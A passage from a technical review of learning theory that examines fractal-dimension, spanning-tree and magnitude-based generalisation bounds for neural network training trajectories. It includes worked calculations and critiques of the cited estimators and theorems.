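With 50,000 examples and 95% confidence, this bound is about 0.024 for $\beta=1/n$ and reaches 1 at $\beta\approx81/n$. It contains no dimension or information term, but it does not bound the worst-case gap. Chandramoorthy and colleagues also show that $\beta$ is of order $1/(n(1-\lambda))$, where $\lambda$ is the rate at which a Markov model of the loss approaches its long-run distribution. Faster mixing (a smaller $\lambda$) reduces $\beta$, which means training is more stable.

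The experiments used VGG16 and ResNet18, trained on CIFAR-10 for 1,200 epochs at a constant step size, with between 0% and 50% of the labels corrupted. Four VGG16 runs from different starting points visited different weights but settled to similar test accuracies, which supports the assumption about averages. On VGG16, a lower bound on $\beta$ from 45 pairs of runs increased with the amount of label noise. On ResNet18, ordering the five noise levels by the autocorrelation of the test loss, a rough stand-in for slow mixing, gave the same order as the generalisation gap. The gap was smaller at 50% noise than at intermediate levels because the network could no longer fit the training data. Computing the autocorrelation requires test data, so it cannot replace a test set.

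### Riddled basins

Ly and Gong found that even a tiny change in the starting point can change where a run ends up. In their four-weight network, some runs approach the plane of equal hidden units, some approach the plane of opposite ones, and others diverge. The basin of the first plane, which is the set of starting points that lead to it, is riddled, meaning that every neighbourhood of every point in the basin, however small, has a positive share of points that lead elsewhere. This happens because the chaotic attractor pulls nearby runs towards the plane on average but contains exceptional periodic points that push them away.

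If two starting points differ by at most $\varepsilon$, the probability that they lead to different outcomes scales like $\varepsilon^{0.08}$. Halving this probability requires starting points almost 6,000 times closer together.

Deep networks showed similar signs. For a 12-layer VGG network trained on MNIST with 50% label noise, a grid of 255 by 255 starting points led to 1,772 different destinations, distinguished by which units had vanished from the last hidden layer. Reducing $\varepsilon$ by ten orders of magnitude did not measurably change the probability of different outcomes. Even changing the least significant bit of a weight gave a different outcome in about 48% of cases. These results are consistent with riddling but do not prove it, because the experiments are finite.

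An attractor that accounts for all starting points must include all of these destinations, although a single run reaches only one. In the four-weight network, the two planes contain the same functions, because reversing the signs of both weights of a tanh unit leaves its output unchanged. Runs that reach different planes can therefore have the same long-run average loss, even though nobody can predict which plane a run will reach. In the VGG network, pairs of runs from nearby starting points disagreed on only about 2.9% of inputs on average, so their zero-one losses over the full set of inputs differ by at most about 0.029 on average, however far apart their weights are.

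## Estimating the dimension from a recorded training run

The dimension formulas for iterated function systems and random attractors use the Jacobians of the updates. Another approach is to save the weights at many steps of a run and estimate a dimension from the distances between them. This needs no model of the noise and works with any optimiser. In *Intrinsic Dimension, Persistent Homology and Generalization in Neural Networks*, Birdal, Lou and colleagues (2021) developed a method based on minimum spanning trees, which later studies of training trajectories have mostly used.

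### Box counting in a million dimensions

One method is to divide the weight space into cubes of side $s$, count the cubes that contain a saved iterate, and measure how fast the count grows as $s$ shrinks. In a space of 1.65 million dimensions, a cube's diagonal is about $1{,}285s$, so two points almost that far apart can share a cube. Yet two points only $s/1{,}000$ apart usually lie in different cubes if the difference between them is spread evenly over the coordinates, because a boundary has to separate them in only one coordinate. The count at side $s$ therefore mixes distances that differ by a factor of about a million.

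Balls avoid this problem, but the distances in a short random walk still span only a small range of scales. If the iterates are independent draws around a fixed point, all distances between them are nearly equal. The number of balls needed to cover 1,000 such iterates jumps from 1 to 1,000 at a single radius, so there is no slope to measure.

Box counting is hard to automate even in the plane. Jaquette and Schweinhart (2019), in *Fractal Dimension Estimation with Persistent Homology*, sampled a million points from the Sierpinski triangle, a fractal of dimension 1.585. The log-log plot of box count against box width looked straight over a wide range of widths, but only very specific endpoints for the fitted line gave estimates as accurate as those from spanning trees. The best endpoints also changed unpredictably with the sample size and the fractal.

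### Minimum spanning trees and lifetime sums

A spanning tree on $n$ points is a set of $n-1$ edges that connects all of them, and the minimum spanning tree is the one with the smallest total length. Kruskal's algorithm builds it by going through the pairs of points from the closest to the farthest and adding an edge whenever the two points are not yet connected. For a finite set $W$ and an exponent $\alpha>0$, the lifetime sum is

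$$E_\alpha(W)=\sum_{e}|e|^\alpha,$$

where $e$ runs over the edges of the minimum spanning tree and $|e|$ is the length of the edge.

The name comes from persistent homology, a method that describes a set of points by the shapes that appear and disappear as balls grow around them. Degree zero concerns only connected pieces. At first every point is a separate piece, and when the balls of two pieces touch, the pieces merge and one of them ends. A piece's lifetime, the radius at which it ends, is half the length of an edge in the minimum spanning tree, so the lifetimes can be calculated from the edge lengths and vice versa. Higher degrees track loops and cavities, but Jaquette and Schweinhart found these impractical to compute in more than three dimensions.

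How fast the lifetime sum grows with the number of points depends on the dimension of the set they fill. If $n$ points are evenly spaced on a segment of length 1, the edges have length about $1/n$, so the sum is 1 for $\alpha=1$, whatever the value of $n$, and about $\sqrt n$ for $\alpha=\tfrac12$. If the points form a square grid inside a unit square, the edges have length about $1/\sqrt n$, so the sum is about $\sqrt n$ for $\alpha=1$ and stays near 1 for $\alpha=2$. In both cases, the dimension is the smallest $\alpha$ for which the sum doesn't keep growing with $n$.

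The persistent homology dimension of a bounded set $A$ generalises this:

$$\dim_{\mathrm{PH}}A=\inf\bigl\{\alpha>0:\ \text{there is a } C \text{ with } E_\alpha(W)\le C\text{ for every finite }W\subset A\bigr\}.$$

Kozma, Lotker and Stupp (2006) proved in *The minimal spanning tree and the upper box dimension* that this number equals the upper box dimension in every metric space. They used only spanning trees and did not mention homology.

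The first of the proof's two halves assumes that $\alpha$ is below the upper box dimension. Then, for suitable small radii $\varepsilon$, the set contains so many disjoint balls that their number times $\varepsilon^\alpha$ is as large as we like. The centres are at least $\varepsilon$ apart, so every edge of the tree on these centres has length at least $\varepsilon$, and the lifetime sum is unbounded.

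Now let $\alpha$ be above the upper box dimension, with $s$ between the two. For every edge longer than $\varepsilon$, we put a ball of radius $\varepsilon/3$ around the endpoint that joined the tree later. These balls are disjoint, so there are at most $C\varepsilon^{-s}$ such edges. The edges with lengths between $2^{-k-1}$ and $2^{-k}$ therefore contribute at most about $2^{ks}\cdot2^{-k\alpha}$ to the sum. Summing over $k$ gives a finite bound that does not depend on the number of points.

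*Persistent Homology and the Upper Box Dimension* (Schweinhart, 2018) extended the result to higher degrees under extra conditions. Dupuis and colleagues (2023) proved an extension that is more useful for training runs: the degree-zero theorem also holds for pseudo-metrics such as the loss-based distance $\rho_S$. Under $\rho_S$, two networks with the same loss on every training example are joined by an edge of length zero, which adds nothing to the sum. The same procedure can therefore estimate either the Euclidean or the loss-based dimension of a trajectory.

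### From a growth rate to an estimate

Nobody can check all finite subsets of an infinite set, so the algorithm relies on a growth law. If $n$ points are spread fairly evenly over a set of dimension $d$, neighbours are about $n^{-1/d}$ apart. The lifetime sum is then about $n\cdot n^{-\alpha/d}=n^{1-\alpha/d}$, provided that $\alpha<d$. On a plot of $\log E_\alpha$ against $\log n$ the slope is $m=1-\alpha/d$, and solving for $d$ gives $\alpha/(1-m)$. *A fractal dimension for measures via persistent homology* (2018) used this idea for probability distributions, and Birdal and colleagues adapted it to training runs:

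1. Save the last $K$ iterates of the run.
2. Choose $n$ of them at random, starting with a small $n$.
3. Build the minimum spanning tree on these $n$ iterates and compute the lifetime sum $E_\alpha$.
4. Increase $n$ by a fixed amount and repeat until $n$ reaches $K$.
5. Fit a straight line to $\log E_\alpha$ against $\log n$, and call its slope $m$.
6. Return $\alpha/(1-m)$.

One group saved 1,000 iterates for AlexNet, a convolutional image classifier, and 200 for each of its other networks. Dupuis and colleagues saved 5,000 iterates and used a loss-based distance between them.

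Birdal and colleagues set $\alpha=1$ and assume that the dimension is above 1. The method cannot detect a lower dimension. The Cantor set, for instance, has dimension 0.63. All its points lie on a line, so the tree joins neighbours, and its length is the distance between the two outermost points. This distance stays close to 1 as $n$ grows, so the slope is about 0 and the estimate is about 1.

### Drift, random walk and noise around a point

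The estimate also depends on how the iterates move, as we show with a calculation that is not from the literature. Suppose a run in very many dimensions has 4,000 saved iterates. We compute the lifetime sum with $\alpha=1$, first using every fourth iterate and then using all of them, in three idealised cases.

- **Straight drift.** Every update moves the weights by 1 in the same direction. The tree is a straight line from the first iterate to the last, and using more points does not change its length.
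- **Random walk.** Every update moves the weights by 1 in a new random direction. In high dimension these directions are nearly perpendicular, so iterates $j$ steps apart are at a distance of about $\sqrt j$. The tree joins successive points. Its edges have length 2 when we use every fourth iterate and length 1 when we use all of them.
- **Independent noise.** Every iterate is a fixed point plus a fresh random vector of length 1. All distances are then about $\sqrt2$, and every additional point adds another edge of that length.

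| Motion | Sum for 1,000 iterates | Sum for 4,000 iterates | Slope | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight drift | 4,000 | 4,000 | 0 | 1 |
| Random walk | 2,000 | 4,000 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Independent noise | 1,410 | 5,660 | 1 | infinite |

The estimates 1 and 2 are the dimensions of a line and a Brownian path. Independent noise in $d$ dimensions fills a $d$-dimensional region, so a huge estimate is correct in a sense, but its value is meaningless. A tree on $n$ points has $n-1$ edges, and this small correction alone changes the estimate from infinity to about −1,850.

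Near a minimum, SGD behaves like something between a random walk and independent noise. In a simple model, each update pulls the weights back towards the minimum by a fraction $\kappa$ of their distance from it and then adds fresh noise, with $\kappa=\eta a$ for step size $\eta$ in a direction of curvature $a$. The expected squared distance between iterates $j$ steps apart is then proportional to $1-(1-\kappa)^j$. It grows like $j$ at first, as in a random walk, and levels off after about $1/\kappa$ steps as the correlation between the iterates fades.

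With the same 1,000 and 4,000 iterates, the estimate is 2.0 for $\kappa=0.01$, 2.2 for $\kappa=0.1$ and 4.4 for $\kappa=0.5$. If the curvature is fixed, a larger $\kappa$ means a larger step size. A longer recording also raises the estimate. At $\kappa=0.01$, the estimate is 2.2 when the 4,000 saved iterates are spread over 40,000 updates and 6.3 when they are spread over 400,000. In continuous time, the path of this kind of motion has dimension 2 regardless of the strength of the pull. Two runs can therefore give different estimates because their step sizes or recording windows differ, even if their paths have the same dimension.

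Real networks have many curvatures at once, so the numbers would differ, but Birdal and colleagues report a change in the same direction. For LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, on CIFAR-10, their estimate rose from 3.21 to 4.2 when the step size increased tenfold. Both values are above 2, the largest dimension a stable Lévy path can have. Iterates that keep returning to the same region would explain this, although errors from using few points could contribute.

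Birdal and colleagues also plotted the distances between all pairs of the last 200 iterates. For runs with low estimates, the plots had clear blocks, meaning the iterates formed clusters. They interpret this clustering as the diffusion and jumps of a heavy-tailed process, but acknowledge that they have no rigorous proof.

### The estimate limits the dimension from below

To use the estimate in a generalisation bound, we need to know on which side of the true dimension it lies. Let $d^*$ be the upper box dimension of the trajectory. Birdal and colleagues prove that for every $\epsilon>0$ and every positive $\alpha<d^*+\epsilon$ there is a constant $D$ such that all sets $W_n$ of $n$ points on the trajectory satisfy

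$$E_\alpha(W_n)\le D\,n^{1-\alpha/(d^*+\epsilon)}.$$

The exponent on the right is the fastest possible growth, and a particular sequence of samples may grow more slowly. If $m$ is the slope in the limit of large $n$, then

$$m\le1-\frac{\alpha}{d^*+\epsilon},\qquad\text{so}\qquad\frac{\alpha}{1-m}\le d^*+\epsilon.$$

Since $\epsilon$ can be as small as we like, the estimate is at most the true dimension when $\alpha<d^*$. Binnie, Dłotko and colleagues (2025) state this inequality in *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods*. Schweinhart (2018), in *Fractal Dimension and the Persistent Homology of Random Geometric Complexes*, had already proved the corresponding result for the expected lifetime sums of random samples.

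Birdal and colleagues say their result can be used to "estimate an upper bound of the intrinsic dimension". They print the inequality as $d^*+\epsilon\le m/(1-\alpha)$. This inequality is reversed, and its denominator is zero at $\alpha=1$, the value they use. Their algorithm returns the correct expression, $\alpha/(1-m)$.

The generalisation bounds increase with the dimension, so an upper limit on the dimension would give a valid bound on the generalisation gap, but a lower limit does not. For example, with 50,000 examples, a Lipschitz constant of 10 and no data dependence, Theorem 2 of Şimşekli and colleagues gives a bound of 0.28 for an estimated dimension of 3.2. If the true dimension were 50, which is consistent with that estimate, the theorem would guarantee only 0.99. A low estimate therefore does not guarantee that a network generalises well, even if every other assumption holds.

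The estimate equals the dimension only if the lifetime sums grow as fast as the inequality allows. Schweinhart proved that they do, with high probability, if the points are drawn independently from an Ahlfors regular distribution. Şimşekli and colleagues needed Ahlfors regularity, a condition on small balls, to equate the box and Hausdorff dimensions. Birdal and colleagues removed it from the theorem and present this as an advantage of their approach, but the known guarantee for the estimator still relies on it.

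Without regularity, the estimated dimension can depend on $\alpha$. Jaquette and Schweinhart drew a million points from the attractor of the Rulkov map, a chaotic system in the plane. The average estimate was 1.62 with $\alpha=\tfrac12$ and 1.87 with $\alpha=1$, though the set has only one upper box dimension. Even with regularity, a slope fitted over a limited range of $n$ can depend on the range. This happens for a regular distribution that Schweinhart constructed, similar to the one on the Cantor set, because the ratio of $E_\alpha$ to $n^{1-\alpha/d}$ keeps oscillating as $n$ grows.

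The inequality applies only in the limit of large $n$. Over a finite range, the constant $D$ affects the slope, so the fitted value can be above or below the true dimension.

### Tests with a known answer

Birdal and colleagues tested their algorithm on simulated stable Lévy paths in 128 dimensions. The paths had between 100 and 1,500 points, and their tail index $\beta$, which equals their fractal dimension, was between 1 and 2. The method should work here because $n$ points at equal time intervals have a typical spacing of $n^{-1/\beta}$, so the lifetime sum for $\alpha=1$ grows like $n^{1-1/\beta}$.

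With more points, the estimates became smoother and approached the correct values, but stayed slightly high. Random sampling may explain some of the overestimate. In the random-walk example, choosing 1,000 of the 4,000 iterates at random instead of at equal intervals makes the tree about 8% shorter, because unequal gaps have a smaller average square root than equal gaps with the same mean. The tree on all 4,000 iterates is unchanged, so the estimate rises from 2 to about 2.26.

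Birdal and colleagues compared their spanning-tree estimates with those of TwoNN, an estimator that uses only the distances from each point to its two nearest neighbours. If the density of points is nearly constant at that scale, the ratio of the larger distance to the smaller exceeds $x$ with probability $x^{-d}$, where $d$ is the dimension. TwoNN estimates $d$ by fitting this law. It performed worse than the spanning-tree method on the Lévy paths, which Birdal and colleagues say violate the density assumption. TwoNN can work well on points sampled from spheres, where the assumption holds. The correlation dimension, which measures how the share of pairs within a given distance changes with that distance, did only slightly worse than spanning trees on the Lévy paths.

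When Birdal and colleagues raised $\alpha$ from 0.5 to 2.5, the estimate first fell and then rose, and $\alpha=1$ gave reasonable results for a wide range of dimensions. Jumps in the path would explain the rise at large $\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is above the tail index, a few of the longest jumps dominate the lifetime sum, so the sum hardly grows with $n$. The slope is then near 0, so the estimate is near $\alpha$. Choosing the best $\alpha$ would require knowing the dimension in advance.

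Ordinary least squares and three outlier-resistant methods of fitting the line gave nearly the same dimension, so the points on the plot must have been close to a line. The estimate could still be inaccurate, because Jaquette and Schweinhart found that the error of the fit and the variation between repeated samples are both poor indicators of the distance from the true dimension.

These tests are encouraging for paths that resemble stable Lévy motion. But the simulated paths had no force pulling them back to a minimum, so the tests do not cover the confined motion for which the calculation above gives inflated values. The tests also used only 128 dimensions, whereas a network can have a million parameters.

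High dimensions are also hard to estimate because the correct slope is very close to 1. Binnie and colleagues note that an error of $\epsilon$ in the slope changes the estimate from $d$ to $d/(1-\epsilon d)$ when $\alpha=1$. If $d=2$, an error of 0.01 gives 2.04. If $d=50$, the same error gives 100, and an error of 0.03 gives −100. The method can therefore distinguish a dimension of 2 from 3 fairly reliably, but it can barely distinguish 50 from 100.

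Small samples are also a concern in newer uses of the estimator. *Short-PHD* (2025) uses it to detect text written by language models and reports difficulties with short texts, which provide few points. With few points, random subsamples cannot easily avoid places where the points happen to be dense. *IdEst* (2026) uses minimum spanning trees and the same slope formula to measure the dimension of learned representations. Binnie and colleagues compared many estimators and found that settings tuned on benchmark data often overfit, so they may not work well on other data.

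### What the number means for a finite list

Dupuis and colleagues acknowledge that a finite list of iterates has dimension 0 and treat the list as an approximation to a full trajectory. They justify this by noting that the persistent homology dimension of an infinite set is itself defined through finite subsets. But the definition uses finite subsets of every size, and a list of 5,000 iterates has none with more than 5,000 points. If we continued the algorithm beyond $n=5{,}000$ by drawing the same iterates again, the repeats would add edges of length zero, the lifetime sum would stop growing, and the slope would fall to 0.

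The estimate therefore describes a hypothetical infinite set, and the data do not determine which one. Binnie and colleagues point out that a smooth curve can pass through any finite set of points, so only the distribution a dataset came from has an intrinsic dimension. For a training run, the infinite set could be a continuous path through the saved iterates or the set they would fill if training went on forever. If the iterates fluctuate randomly around a minimum, the path might have dimension 2 while the long-run set has as many dimensions as the noise.

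Successive iterates also depend on each other, while Schweinhart's theorem requires independent points. Choosing iterates at random does not make them independent draws from the long-run distribution, because they all come from the same short stretch of training. If iterates stay correlated for 100,000 updates, as they do along directions with very small curvature, 5,000 successive iterates cover only a small part of the region the run will eventually visit.

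Tan, García-Redondo and colleagues (2024) tested whether the estimate changes as training continues in *On the Limitations of Fractal Dimension as a Measure of Generalization*. They trained three types of network to convergence, continued for another 15,000 updates, and computed the dimension separately for each block of 5,000. The Euclidean estimates changed by less than 1% on average, and the loss-based ones by up to 7%.

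Tan and colleagues also conclude that the runs kept a consistent order from block to block. For AlexNet on CIFAR-10, the Euclidean estimates support this, with a rank correlation of 0.92 between the first and last blocks. The correlation for the loss-based estimates was only 0.14, so the orders in those two blocks were nearly unrelated. These runs varied only in their random seed, so the differences between them may have been too small to measure.

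Stable values across blocks of equal length suggest that the motion had become steady, but they do not show that the estimate had converged to a dimension. Steady noise around a minimum gives similar values in every block of 5,000 iterates and a different value in a block of 50,000. Comparing blocks of different lengths, or saving only every tenth iterate, would test convergence more directly.

### Cost

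Saving 5,000 iterates of a network with 1.65 million weights takes about 33 gigabytes in single precision. The Euclidean estimate needs about 12.5 million pairwise distances. All the subsamples can use the same distances, and building the spanning trees from them takes comparatively little computation. Birdal and colleagues bound the computation at order $kn^{2.4}$ for $k$ sample sizes up to $n$. Much larger samples are possible in low dimensions, and Jaquette and Schweinhart built trees on a million points in eight dimensions. Binnie and colleagues mention a shortcut that keeps only the edges between near neighbours before building the tree.

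The loss-based distance requires less storage, since one can record the losses during the run and discard the weights. But it requires computing the loss of every sampled iterate on every training example. For 5,000 iterates, that takes 5,000 passes through the training set, 50 times as many as 100 epochs of training, though without the gradient calculations. Tan and colleagues spent most of their computing time on this estimate.

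Dupuis and colleagues therefore tried computing the distance using random subsets of 2% to 99% of the training examples, for fully connected networks trained on MNIST and on California house prices. With 40% of the examples, the estimated dimension was almost identical to the one from the full training set.

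## Bounds for a finite list of iterates

A recorded run is a finite list of weight vectors, so its dimension is 0. Estimators of the dimension compute some quantity at finite sizes or scales and then work out how fast it grows. Andreeva and colleagues avoid the problem of zero dimension by putting such quantities directly into the bound, without taking a limit. They prove three theorems, in which the complexity of the trajectory is its covering number, its lifetime sum or its positive magnitude.

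The theorems hold for every $n$ and need no regularity condition on the trajectory. The loss must lie between 0 and $B$. We may measure distances between iterates with any $\rho$ for which the loss-based distance $\rho_S(w,w')$ is at most $L\rho(w,w')$. This includes the loss-based distance, with $L=1$, and the Euclidean distance if the loss is $L$-Lipschitz. The recording may start and stop at times that depend on the data.

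### The covering number and the spanning tree

With probability at least $1-\zeta$, for every $\delta>0$,

$$\max_{w\in W_S}\bigl(R(w)-\hat R_S(w)\bigr)\le2L\delta+2B\sqrt{\frac{2\log N_\delta(W_S)}{n}}+3B\sqrt{\frac{I_\infty(S,W_S)+\log(1/\zeta)}{2n}}.$$

The proof applies the PAC-Bayesian bound of Dupuis and colleagues with the prior averaged over all training sets. With this prior, the log density ratio is at most the total mutual information $I_\infty$. Because $I_\infty$ is a fixed number, we can choose the best $\lambda$ in advance. The worst-case gap is then at most twice the Rademacher complexity of the list plus the last term above. A covering argument bounds the Rademacher complexity, just as for a fixed set.

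The proof also assumes that the probability of any given collection of trajectories varies continuously with the training set. Andreeva and colleagues call this assumption very mild. It holds automatically if there are only countably many possible examples, but it generally fails for SGD on continuous data, where $I_\infty$ is typically infinite anyway.

The second theorem replaces the first two terms with

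$$\frac{2B}{\sqrt n}+2B\sqrt{\frac{2\log\bigl(1+K\,E_\alpha(W_S)\bigr)}{n}},\qquad K=2\Bigl(\frac{2L\sqrt n}{B}\Bigr)^{\alpha},$$

where $E_\alpha$ is the lifetime sum, computed from the edges of the minimum spanning tree, and $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1.

To prove the theorem, Andreeva and colleagues place as many disjoint balls of radius $r$ as possible, each centred at an iterate. Balls of twice the radius with the same centres cover the whole list, since any uncovered iterate could be the centre of another small ball. The path along the tree from the centre of each small ball to the first iterate outside the ball is longer than $r$, and at most two of these paths can share an edge. A tree that connects $P\ge2$ balls therefore has total length at least $Pr/2$. Since $\alpha\le1$, the same argument gives $E_\alpha\ge Pr^\alpha/2$, so a short tree implies a small covering number. Setting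 $2r=B/(L\sqrt n)$ gives the theorem.

At $\alpha=0$, the lifetime sum is the number of edges, so the theorem uses the number of iterates, up to a factor of 2. Andreeva and colleagues use $\alpha=1$ in their experiments.

Leroux and colleagues present the lifetime sum as a refinement of the covering number, which they consider largely insensitive to the geometry of the trajectory. The lifetime sum may well be a better predictor, but its bound is never tighter than the covering-number bound, because the proof first bounds the gap by the covering number and then bounds the covering number by the lifetime sum.

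### Magnitude and positive magnitude

Leinster introduced magnitude in 2006, as *The geometry of magnitude for finite metric spaces* (2025) recounts. People have since used it to measure biodiversity, among other things. Solow and Polasky interpreted it as an effective number of species, according to *The magnitude of a metric space* (2016). For a list of iterates, magnitude is an effective number of points, and a group of iterates close together counts as little more than one point.

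To define it, choose a scale $s>0$ and call $e^{-s\rho(a,b)}$ the similarity of $a$ and $b$. It is 1 if the points coincide and close to 0 if they are much further apart than $1/s$. A weighting gives each point $b$ a number $\beta(b)$ such that

$$\sum_{b}e^{-s\rho(a,b)}\beta(b)=1\qquad\text{for every point }a.$$

The magnitude is the sum of all the weights.

For two points at distance $t$ and $s=1$, both weights are equal by symmetry, so each satisfies $\beta(1+e^{-t})=1$. The magnitude is therefore

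$$\frac{2}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

The magnitude of the two points is 1.05 at distance 0.1, 1.46 at distance 1 and 1.99 at distance 5, so it rises from about one to about two as the points move apart. A larger $s$ has the same effect as a larger distance, and for any finite set the magnitude tends to the number of distinct points as $s$ grows.

*The magnitude of metric spaces* (2010) proves that the weights are always positive when there are at most three points. With more points, some weights can be negative. One example is a central point with ten others at distance 1 from it in perpendicular directions. At $s=1$, each outer point has weight 0.345. Together they contribute 1.27 to the equation for the centre, so the centre's weight must be −0.27 for the sum to equal 1.

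Andreeva and colleagues define the positive magnitude, PMag, as the sum of only the positive weights. In this example PMag is 3.45, while the magnitude is 3.18. The two are equal for any set of two points, and for any finite set at a large enough scale.

Some finite metric spaces have no weighting. *Positive definite metric spaces* (2010) describes a class of spaces that always have one. This class includes every finite set of points in Euclidean space, and also finite sets under the sum of absolute differences. The loss-based distance is of this second kind because it compares lists of $n$ losses. Two iterates with identical losses count as one point.

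The third theorem replaces the complexity terms with

$$\frac2s\log\mathrm{PMag}(Ls\,W_S)+\frac{sB^2}{n},$$

where $Ls\,W_S$ is the list with all distances multiplied by $Ls$.

The proof is short. Take the loss-based distance, and let $g(w)=\frac1n\sum_i\sigma_i\ell(w,z_i)$ be the average loss with random signs. For a given pattern of signs, let $a$ be the iterate at which $g$ is largest. The difference $g(a)-g(b)$ is never more than $\rho_S(a,b)$. If we also drop the negative weights, the equation for $a$ becomes

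$$1\le\sum_b e^{-s(g(a)-g(b))}\beta(b)_+,$$

where $\beta(b)_+$ is $\beta(b)$ if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Multiplying by $e^{sg(a)}$ gives

$$e^{s\max g}\le\sum_b\beta(b)_+\,e^{sg(b)}.$$

For each fixed $b$, the average of $e^{sg(b)}$ over the signs is at most $e^{s^2B^2/2n}$, so the average of the whole sum is at most the positive magnitude times this factor. Taking the logarithm and dividing by $s$ bounds the Rademacher complexity.

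The same proof with a weight of 1 for every iterate gives Massart's lemma, which the covering argument uses. Positive magnitude improves on the lemma by giving less weight to iterates that are close together. The theorem does not use ordinary magnitude because the proof needs positive weights, and ordinary magnitude allows negative ones.

Computing the weights for 5,000 iterates requires solving 5,000 linear equations, which Andreeva and colleagues do approximately with an iterative method. Their vision transformers have between 2.7 and 8 million parameters, too many to store for all 5,000 iterates. For the Euclidean distance, they therefore project the iterates onto a random lower-dimensional subspace, which should change distances by at most about 5%.

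### How much can geometry contribute?

The complexity term is small for any list of realistic length. For 5,000 iterates, the covering number is at most 5,000 at every radius. We can therefore let $\delta$ go to 0 in the first theorem, and with 50,000 examples and $B=1$ the complexity term is at most

$$2\sqrt{\frac{2\log5{,}000}{50{,}000}}\approx0.037,$$

whatever the geometry. For the lists of 1,000 and 200 iterates that Birdal and colleagues used, the limits are 0.033 and 0.029. It would take about $10^{53}$ separate iterates to raise the term to 0.14, the gap that Zhang and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10.

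The table shows the complexity terms for three hypothetical lists of 5,000 iterates under the loss-based distance. The lifetime sum uses $\alpha=1$. The positive magnitude uses the scale $s=\sqrt n$, which Andreeva and colleagues suggest because both terms of its bound then shrink like $1/\sqrt n$.

| List of 5,000 iterates | Covering number | Lifetime sum | Positive magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
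| All losses identical | 0 | 0.009 | 0.004 |
| Ten very tight clusters, 0.1 apart | 0.019 | 0.042 | 0.025 |
| All iterates 0.1 apart | 0.037 | 0.055 | 0.081 |

All three measures rank the lists in the same order, but counting the iterates gives a bound of 0.037 in every row. For the ten clusters, the lifetime sum already gives a worse bound than the count. In the last row, the positive magnitude matches the count only at a scale of about 920, four times $\sqrt n$.

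Andreeva and colleagues also use the much smaller scale $s=0.01$. If all pairs in a long list are at distance $t$, the first term is then close to $2t$, which is 0.20 for the last row of the table. At this scale the positive magnitude depends mostly on how far the iterates spread out and very little on how many there are. It could still be a useful predictor, although the guarantee is weaker.

### What the data-dependence term has to supply

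Suppose a network has an accuracy gap of 0.29 on CIFAR-10 and is one of 5,000 recorded iterates. The complexity term is at most 0.037, so the last term of the theorem must be at least 0.253. Solving for the total mutual information at 95% confidence shows that the data and the trajectory must share at least about 710 nats, unless the run is one of the 5% for which the bound may fail. This calculation uses the paper's constants but does not appear in the paper.

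We can get a stronger result without any geometry. The plain union bound over a list of $m$ iterates, with the total mutual information added to pay for the dependence on the data, gives with probability at least $1-\zeta$

$$\max_{w\in W_S}\bigl(R(w)-\hat R_S(w)\bigr)\le B\sqrt{\frac{\log m+I_\infty+\log(1/\zeta)}{2n}}.$$

The next table compares the total mutual information that the two bounds require, again for 5,000 iterates. Zhang and colleagues measured the first gap with correct labels and the last with random labels.

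| Accuracy gap | Nats required by the covering theorem | Nats required by the counting bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 115 | 1,950 |
| 0.29 | 710 | 8,400 |
| 0.90 | 8,300 | 81,000 |

The counting bound is the tighter of the two because it takes more information to reach the same gap. Its whole right side is smaller than just the last term of the three theorems whenever $\log m\le8(I_\infty+\log(1/\zeta))$, so under that condition the theorems can't be tighter, however the iterates are arranged. At 95% confidence, the condition holds for every list of up to about 25 billion iterates, even if $I_\infty$ is 0.

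The constant 3 in the theorems is part of the reason, and a better proof might reduce it, but the possible gain over the counting bound is small. If the complexity term disappeared and the constant were 1, the bound would equal the one for a single weight vector. For 5,000 iterates, that is at most 0.005 below the counting bound, and the difference shrinks as $I_\infty$ grows.

Andreeva and colleagues say they know of no way to evaluate the mutual information between a random set and the data, and that they mainly want to demonstrate a correlation with the gap. The theorems offer limited support for such a correlation. The total mutual information $I_\infty$ depends on the algorithm, its settings and the data distribution, so it is the same for every run with the same settings. Between such runs, the covering bound can differ by at most 0.037. Between runs with different settings it could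 differ much more, but only through $I_\infty$. Geometry could still predict large differences in the gap if tightly clustered trajectories also contained less information about the data, which is plausible but not established by any of the three theorems.

The zero-one loss is bounded, and Andreeva and colleagues point out that using it for both the distance and the gap matches their theory exactly. But if every iterate in the list classifies the whole training set correctly, all their training losses are 0, and so are the distances between them. The covering number, the lifetime sum and the positive magnitude are then 1, 0 and 1, their smallest possible values. This is true for both correct and random labels, so the complexity terms are the same for a gap of 0.14 as for one of 0.90.

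Andreeva and colleagues start their experiments from networks with 100% training accuracy. Under the zero-one distance, their measures can therefore vary only if training errors reappear as training continues, which presumably happens more often with large steps. Under a cross-entropy distance, the measures can also vary among networks that make no training errors. But the theorems, like those for the loss-based dimension, do not cover a cross-entropy distance combined with an accuracy gap.

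### Stability in place of mutual information

*Stability, Complexity and Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* gives versions of the second and third theorems without the mutual information. They assume trajectory stability with parameter $\beta_n$, which limits how much the losses along the trajectory change when we replace one training example. For a finite list and any $\alpha$ in $(0,1]$, the expected worst-case gap is at most

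$$\beta_n^{1/3}\Bigl(2+2B+2B\,\mathbb E\sqrt{2\log\bigl(1+K\,E_\alpha(W_S)\bigr)}\Bigr),$$

and for any $\lambda>0$ it is also at most

$$\beta_n^{1/3}\Bigl(2+\lambda B+\frac{2B}\lambda\,\mathbb E\log\mathrm{PMag}(s\,W_S)\Bigr),\qquad s=\frac{\lambda L_S}{B\,\beta_n^{1/3}}.$$

Here $K$ is defined as before, with $L$ replaced by $L_S$. This Lipschitz constant has to hold for every possible example, but only between iterates on the list. The distances are Euclidean.

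As in the box-dimension version, the proofs use blocks of $J=\beta_n^{-2/3}$ examples, so the complexity is multiplied by $1/\sqrt J=\beta_n^{1/3}$ instead of $1/\sqrt n$. The natural scale for the positive magnitude also changes, and is of order $n^{1/3}$ instead of $\sqrt n$ if $\beta_n$ is of order $1/n$.

This makes the bound more sensitive to the geometry of the iterates. For $n=50{,}000$ and $\beta_n=1/n$, the factor $\beta_n^{1/3}$ is 0.027, about six times $1/\sqrt n$. With $B=1$ and the block size above, a covering argument gives a bound of 0.054 if all the iterates coincide and 0.28 if there are 5,000 separate ones. The difference between these cases was only 0.037 in the earlier theorem. With $\beta_n=0.0005$, close to some of the paper's estimates for a vision transformer, the two bounds are 0.16 and 0.81.

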